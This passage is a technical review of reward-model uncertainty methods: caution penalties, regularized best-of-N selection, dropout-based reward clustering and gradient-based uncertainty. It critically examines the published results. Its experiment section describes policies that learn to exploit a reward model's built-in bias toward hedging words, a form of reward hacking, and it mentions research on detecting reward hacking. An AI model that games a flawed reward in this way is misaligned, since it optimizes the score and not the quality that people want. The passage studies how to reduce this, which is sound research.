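With s = b, this share is 71% for every N. With caution, the expected shortfall stays below a fixed number, while the quality of the best candidate grows in proportion to √(log N), so the share approaches 100% as N increases.

The proof relies on two assumptions that don't match the experiments. Its predictor learns to imitate a random network, the kind of target that did poorly on GSM8K. More importantly, the predictor trains only on examples in V, where the reward model is right. In the proof's setup, the policy's responses almost always lie partly outside V. A linear predictor trained on them would learn every direction, so its error would be zero everywhere and the penalty would disappear. The theorem therefore applies to a user who has examples from the region where the reward model is reliable, such as its training data. It does not justify using the policy's samples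 instead.

The theorem also does not reproduce the fall in quality that motivates the method. In its linear model, plain selection keeps improving as N grows, only more slowly than it could. Yu and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language or reward modeling, and call their assumptions "somewhat strong". They also acknowledge that all their tasks involve reasoning, and that testing on the same kind of prompts that trained the predictor probably helped their GSM8K results. They expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but have not tested this.

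### A reward model with public training data

The training data for the reward model in these experiments is public. The paper identifies the model only as "OASST DeBERTa", which most likely means the one on OpenAssistant's Hugging Face page, *Reward model trained from human feedback*. That page lists four public datasets: comparisons of answers to web research questions, comparisons of summaries, synthetic instruction-following examples, and Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAssistant's page for an earlier version of the model lists three of the four.

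None of these is a math dataset, so the policy's typical GSM8K solutions are probably unlike most of the reward model's training examples. Caution still worked well on GSM8K, which is further evidence that the penalty helped because it favored responses typical of the policy, not because those responses were close to the reward model's training data.

Anyone could test this directly by training two predictors with the same architecture, one on the reward model's own training pairs and the other on the policy's GSM8K responses. If the first predictor gave similar penalties and prevented the same losses as the second, policy samples would be a good substitute for the missing data. If it did much worse, caution would still be useful, but as a filter for atypical responses. A third predictor, trained on the policy's responses to the original prompts, would test the paper's "gold standard". Yu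 and colleagues had everything they needed for these tests but don't report them.

Yu and colleagues also ran plain best-of-N sampling with two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose training data is unavailable. They found that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell with both, and that the older OpenAssistant model did better than either. They don't report results for caution with the Skywork models, so the method has yet to be tried where a user would need it most.

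### Limiting how far selection can move from the policy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, approach the same problem without estimating the uncertainty of individual scores. (Adam Block worked on both papers.) Instead of always returning the top-scoring response, their method picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Each response gets the weight

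w = max(0, (r − c) / β)

where β sets the caution of the method and c is whatever number makes the average weight equal to 1. The chance of returning a response is its chance under the policy times w.

Suppose four sampled responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the probability of returning each one.

| β | c | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
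| 0.75 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A small β gives ordinary best-of-N selection among these four, and a large β keeps the selection close to the policy. The program uses one batch of responses to find c, then goes through responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

The benefit comes from a limit on the weights. If scores run from 0 to R, no weight can exceed R/β + 1, however many responses the program draws. In the earlier example, where one response in 500 is bad but overrated because of a flaw, best-of-1,000 sampling returned such a response 86% of the time. With a weight of 5, the probability of returning one is 5 × 0.2%, or 1%, and drawing more samples does not raise it.

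Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses, and let C measure how rare good responses are under the policy. (If one response in 10 is good and the ideal is to return only those, C is 10.) Once N is large enough, the method falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

The bound stays the same as N grows further. The corresponding bound for best-of-N sampling includes √(Nε²), which grows without limit, and Huang and colleagues show that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate. With the best β, which is about ε/√C, their method matches the best guarantee possible for any method, up to a constant factor.

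This guarantee does not depend on the reward model's training data, because ε is an average over the policy's own responses. The method therefore suits third-party reward models, and it works through an interface because it needs only scores. But a user can't know ε without some measure of true quality, so choosing β requires labeled examples, as choosing λ does for caution.

Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per question and the best β for each task. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, the policy, on its own. The OpenAssistant model here has 1.4 billion parameters and is apparently not the one Yu and colleagues used.

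| Reward model | Best-of-N | Regularized selection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, the method prevented the loss but gained almost nothing over the policy. It made little difference with the two largest reward models. Results on harder math problems and on multiple-choice questions in math and chemistry were similar or somewhat better, though Huang and colleagues note that many differences were not statistically significant.

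Yu and colleagues call this older method too conservative because it discourages every unusual response, whether or not the reward model misjudges it. They report that caution was more robust on GSM8K, and that combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. Their criticism also applies to caution, to the extent that its penalty measures how typical a response is of the policy. The older method keeps selected responses close to the policy's responses. Yu and colleagues describe it as keeping them close to those seen in reward model training, which is equivalent only when the reward model was trained on responses from that policy.

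Caution still returns the top-ranked candidate, so a large enough search could find responses that benefit from errors in both the reward model and the predictor. There is no guarantee against this outside the linear model, and the experiments stop at 512 responses.

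## Dropout and gradients as uncertainty estimates for a frozen model

Caution needs samples from the policy to train its predictor, but two other approaches use only the reward model's weights and the responses it is scoring. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the score depends on the parameters.

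### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero, where a unit is one of the numbers that a layer of a network passes to the next. With a dropout probability of 0.02, each unit has a 2% chance of becoming zero, and the program divides the others by 0.98 to keep the average the same. Monte Carlo dropout scores the same response several times, with new random choices each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. If four passes give 12, 15, 9 and 12, the standard deviation is 2.4.

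Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the weights. The network learns to fit the data under many random dropout patterns, so each pattern acts as another model that fits the data, and the spread of their predictions resembles that of an ensemble. The dropout method in *RewardUQ* does train with dropout, using a layer just before the language model's output layer. But developers usually train reward models without dropout. Switching off units afterward damages a network that wasn't trained to work without them, so the damaged versions may not fit the training pairs.

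Dropout on the features that feed a linear head shows what the spread can miss. Let c be a feature's contribution to the score, meaning its value times its weight, and let d be the dropout probability. Then

variance of the score = d / (1 − d) × (sum of c² over all features)

In the first section's example head, length has a weight of 0, perhaps because all the training answers were equally long. Length then contributes nothing to the score or its spread, so making an answer ten times the usual length doesn't raise its estimated uncertainty. The spread from dropout deeper in the network has no such simple formula, but it still depends only on the weights and the response.

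The weights do reflect the training data, so the spread could still tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024) tested this on image classifiers by inserting dropout after training. It measured how often an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was 88 to 89% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, but only 57 to 59% for a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

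### Reward clustering

*Discretizing Reward Models* (June 2026) instead uses dropout to address oversensitivity, in which a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses. GRPO makes this problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four equally good responses score 10.0, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.1, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 20 and 20.

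The paper's method, reward clustering, puts similar scores into groups and replaces them with whole numbers:

1. Score each response with several dropout passes to estimate its standard deviation σ.
2. For every pair of responses, calculate the probability that their rewards lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Merge responses into clusters, starting with the most similar, as long as every pair within a cluster has a probability above a threshold p*. Statisticians call this complete linkage.
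4. Rank the clusters by average score and give them the rewards 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The second step assumes that the rewards are independent and normally distributed. If g is the gap between the two scores and s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the probability is

Φ((Δ − g) / s) − Φ((−Δ − g) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Skywork's models, the researchers set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. Suppose response A scores 24 with σ = 3, B scores 20 with σ = 4, and C scores 15 with σ = 3.

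| Pair | Gap g | s | Probability of lying within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 5.0 | 0.88 |
| B and C | 5 | 5.0 | 0.84 |
| A and C | 9 | 4.2 | 0.59 |

The program merges A and B first. C is close enough to B but not to A, so it stays out of their cluster. A and B each get a reward of 2, and C gets 1.

If dropout had instead given A and B standard deviations twice as large, 6 and 8, the probability for A and B would fall to 0.64 and no pair would pass the threshold. The rewards would become 3, 2 and 1, so the method distinguishes A from B more sharply when their scores are less certain. Under the formula, a gap larger than Δ always gives a probability below 0.5, and the paper's thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8, so uncertainty can prevent a merger but never cause one. Even two responses with identical scores stay apart if s exceeds 7.8.

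Unlike the penalties in earlier sections, reward clustering therefore leaves a response with a high but very uncertain score at the top. Since Δ determines which scores are merged, a simpler rule that merges any scores less than Δ apart, without dropout, might work just as well. The paper's comparisons don't include this rule.

Whole-number rewards limit the effect of one extreme score. In the example from Pan and colleagues, a padded answer scored 20 and pushed a good answer's advantage down to −0.15. If each of the four responses in that group formed its own cluster, the good answer's advantage would be 0.45. The padded answer would still have the largest advantage, at 1.34 instead of 1.66, because clustering does not correct the order.

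### Discriminative ability and specificity

*Discretizing Reward Models* measures two properties of a reward model separately. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

discriminative ability = probability that r(a) − r(b) > ε, given that a is better than b

specificity = probability that |r(a) − r(b)| < ε, given that a and b are equally good

The tolerance ε is 10% of the spread of the scores for that prompt, so multiplying all the scores by 10 changes neither measure. Ordinary benchmark pairs always contain a better and a worse response, so they measure only discriminative ability.

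The invented scores for colors of the rainbow in the benchmark section show how discriminative ability and specificity differ. Reward model A gave the correct answers 4.0, 3.6 and 3.1 and the incorrect ones 2.4 and 1.2. If spread means the distance from highest to lowest, it is 2.8 and ε is 0.28. Every correct answer scores more than 0.28 above every incorrect one, so discriminative ability is 100%. But no two correct answers are within 0.28 of each other, and neither are the two incorrect ones, so specificity is 0%. Reward model B also has a discriminative ability of 100%, but its specificity is 50%.

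This calculation, like the researchers' tests, treats all incorrect answers as equally bad, which is debatable. A reward model that scores "pink" above "a bicycle" as a color of the rainbow loses specificity, although most people would probably agree with that ranking.

The researchers also prove that rounding scores to two values improves the average of the two measures in a simplified setting, where responses are either good or bad, the scores have normally distributed noise, and the cutoff is halfway between the average scores of good and bad responses. A user doesn't know those averages. When the researchers used the median score as the cutoff instead, the average of the two measures fell for all four reward models they tested.

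### Results on prompts with several correct answers

The test used the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. GRM and ArmoRM are two other public reward models. Each cell shows the result with the original scores, followed by the result with clustered scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Standard Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
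| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For every model, specificity rose by more than discriminative ability fell. The average of the two measures rose least for Skywork-Reward-V2, by 1.5 points (from 71.7 to 73.2), and each of those figures has a standard deviation of nearly 1 point. The share of better responses that this model failed to separate from worse ones rose from 1.9% to 4.0%.

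The standard Ties score fell for all four models. Accuracy makes up 60% of the score, and a prompt fails on accuracy if even one incorrect answer shares a cluster with a correct one. Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy fell from 88.2 to 67.7. The researchers correctly object that the standard score tolerates a lot of oversensitivity, but a policy gains no reward by replacing a wrong answer with a right one in the same cluster.

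Averaging four dropout scores without clustering did not help. The average of discriminative ability and specificity stayed about the same for three models and dropped from 69.2 to 63.3 for GRM, which suggests that dropout can noticeably damage the scores of a model trained without it.

The researchers used four passes per response, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the estimate can easily be a third of the true value or one and a half times as large. They report that using 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes made almost no difference for the 2024 Skywork model. However, the default setting averages 70.9 in that experiment and 74.9 in the main results. The original scores average 70.8, so clustering had almost no effect there, and the experiment may have used different thresholds. It therefore doesn't show how many passes the main setup needs.

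### Reinforcement learning with clustered rewards

In a controlled experiment, the researchers built a flaw into their own reward models. Most of the training pairs favored responses that followed instructions correctly, but 10% or 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Policies trained on the original scores became more accurate at first and then less so, while hedging increasingly often. One answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". With clustered rewards, the policies hedged less and kept their accuracy. Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10% of the pairs favored hedging, but accuracy collapsed when 20% did.

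This is good evidence that clustering can reduce reward overoptimization when the flaw adds a small bonus to otherwise equal responses. A large bonus would still put bad responses in a higher cluster.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four public reward models. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs for each setting. They tested the policies on instruction following and on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The table gives MATH accuracy with the standard deviation over the three runs. The policy scored 47.2 on MATH before training.

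| Reward model | KL penalty β | Original scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork, 2024 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
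| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Four reward models, two penalties and three tests make 24 comparisons. The researchers count 10 improvements of more than one standard deviation and no regressions. If clustering had no effect, only one or two such improvements would be likely by chance, so clustering probably helped with some of the reward models.

The claim of no regressions is much weaker. With Skywork-Reward-V2 and the higher penalty, average MATH accuracy fell by 18 points, from 51.6 to 33.4. The researchers don't count this as a regression because the standard deviation of 28.3 makes the two ranges overlap. But the standard deviation is that large because one of the three runs failed, with its policy answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The figures are consistent with two runs near 50 and one near 1.

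Checking whether ranges overlap can never reveal a single failed run out of three. Suppose two runs score x and the third scores D points lower. The average is then x − 0.33D and the standard deviation is 0.58D, so the top of the range, which is their sum, is above x however bad the failure. The researchers point out that the same failure occurred with original scores, and one collapse is weak evidence that clustering caused it. Still, none of the three runs with Skywork-Reward-V2's original scores at that penalty collapsed.

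At the lower penalty, clustering also reduced this model's MATH accuracy by 2.3 points. That drop is larger than either standard deviation, but the ranges overlap. The researchers acknowledge that Skywork-Reward-V2 gained least from clustering in these experiments.

Training on clustered scores can also beat training on the original scores and still leave the policy worse than it was before training. With GRM and the lower penalty, clustering raised the MATH result from 39.5 to 45.9, but the untrained policy scored 47.2. Policies trained on the original scores beat the untrained policy in five of the table's eight settings, and those trained on clustered scores did so in four.

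### How much the method needs

Reward clustering, which the researchers call training-free, leaves the reward model's weights unchanged but still needs some labels. They chose Δ and p* using 13 handwritten prompts, for which they had sorted the responses into groups of equal quality. The best Δ was 10 for the Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Reward models have no common scale, so a team would have to repeat this step for each new model. Thirteen prompts take little time to label, but they may not represent the team's own prompts well.

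The method also needs the weights, because a scoring interface doesn't let users switch off units. Pan and colleagues say that repeated passes take too much computation for reinforcement learning with large language models. In these experiments, four passes increased GRPO's running time by only 15%, probably because generating a response takes much longer than scoring it.

The researchers describe dropout on a model trained without it as an inexact but useful estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Their experiments test whether the clustered rewards are useful, but not whether the spread is larger on responses that the reward model misjudges. A team would need to know that before using the spread to choose scores for human review.

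### Gradient-based uncertainty

Wang and Ji argue that the gradient of a model's output with respect to its parameters should be small for familiar inputs, since training has already adjusted the parameters to them, and larger for unfamiliar ones. Their method, REGrad, needs neither the original training data nor any change to the model. For a classifier that gives class c the probability p(c), the uncertainty is

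U = sum over classes of √p(c) × ‖∇ log p(c)‖²

where ∇ log p(c) is the gradient of the log probability and ‖·‖² adds up its squared entries. The full version gives more weight to the gradients of later layers and averages the gradients over several copies of the image with slight random noise.

A reward model has no classes, but a preference pair has two possible outcomes. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins and let g be the gradient of the score gap. REGrad then becomes

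U = (√p (1 − p)² + √(1 − p) p²) × ‖g‖²

The factor in parentheses is 0.35 at p = 0.5 and 0.20 at p = 0.95. Pairs that the model scores about equally therefore get high uncertainty, even if the training data included many similar pairs and labellers disagreed about them.

The other factor, ‖g‖², is also incomplete because it doesn't account for how firmly the training pairs fix each parameter. Laplace-LoRA uses the same kind of gradient but calculates gᵀH⁻¹g, where H contains this information. REGrad has no H and treats all parameters within a layer alike. In the earlier two-feature example, where both head weights are zero, REGrad gives an uncertainty of 0.35 for a one-unit difference on either feature. The Bayesian estimates were 0.1 for the feature the training pairs covered and 0.5 for the other.

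Wang and Ji justify treating the parameters alike by assuming unlimited training data. Their bound on the resulting error becomes small when the number of training examples is much larger than the square of the number of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, that square is 6.4 × 10¹⁹, while Skywork-Reward-V2 had 26 million training pairs. Wang and Ji acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

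All the experiments used image classifiers. The table shows how often an unfamiliar image (a house number from SVHN or a scene from LSUN) got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and GradNorm is an older gradient method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, scenes | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, scenes |
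|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGrad, full version | 92.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 79.1 |
| Laplace approximation, with training data | 91.9 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Entropy | 88.9 | 89.8 | 53.4 | 42.3 |
| GradNorm | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 27.5 |

REGrad did better than a Laplace approximation that used the training data, though that approximation ignored most correlations between parameters to save computation. GradNorm usually gave familiar images higher uncertainty than unfamiliar ones. Gradient size is therefore a useful signal only with the right formula. Finding that formula took tests on inputs known to be unfamiliar, and the user of a third-party reward model can't be sure which inputs are unfamiliar to it.

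REGrad was barely better than entropy at predicting mistakes. On a measure of whether uncertain predictions are more often wrong, REGrad averaged 0.904 over four datasets and entropy averaged 0.902. For a preference pair, entropy requires only the two scores. REGrad did somewhat better in active learning, where it chose which images to label next. Classifiers trained on those images averaged 48.8% accuracy, against 47.7% for inserted dropout, the next best method.

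No published study appears to have tested REGrad on a reward model. Researchers have used gradients to detect reward hacking in a policy's reasoning, but that doesn't show whether gradients can identify unreliable reward scores. Part of the method is also harder to apply to text than to images, because slight noise can't be added directly to a word. The noise would have to go into the vectors that represent the words inside the network.

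Skywork's 2024 reward models would be good for testing both approaches, because their training pairs are public. A researcher could compute H from those pairs and check whether dropout or gradients identify the same responses as uncertain. The researcher could then label a few hundred new pairs to find out which estimate best predicts the reward model's mistakes.
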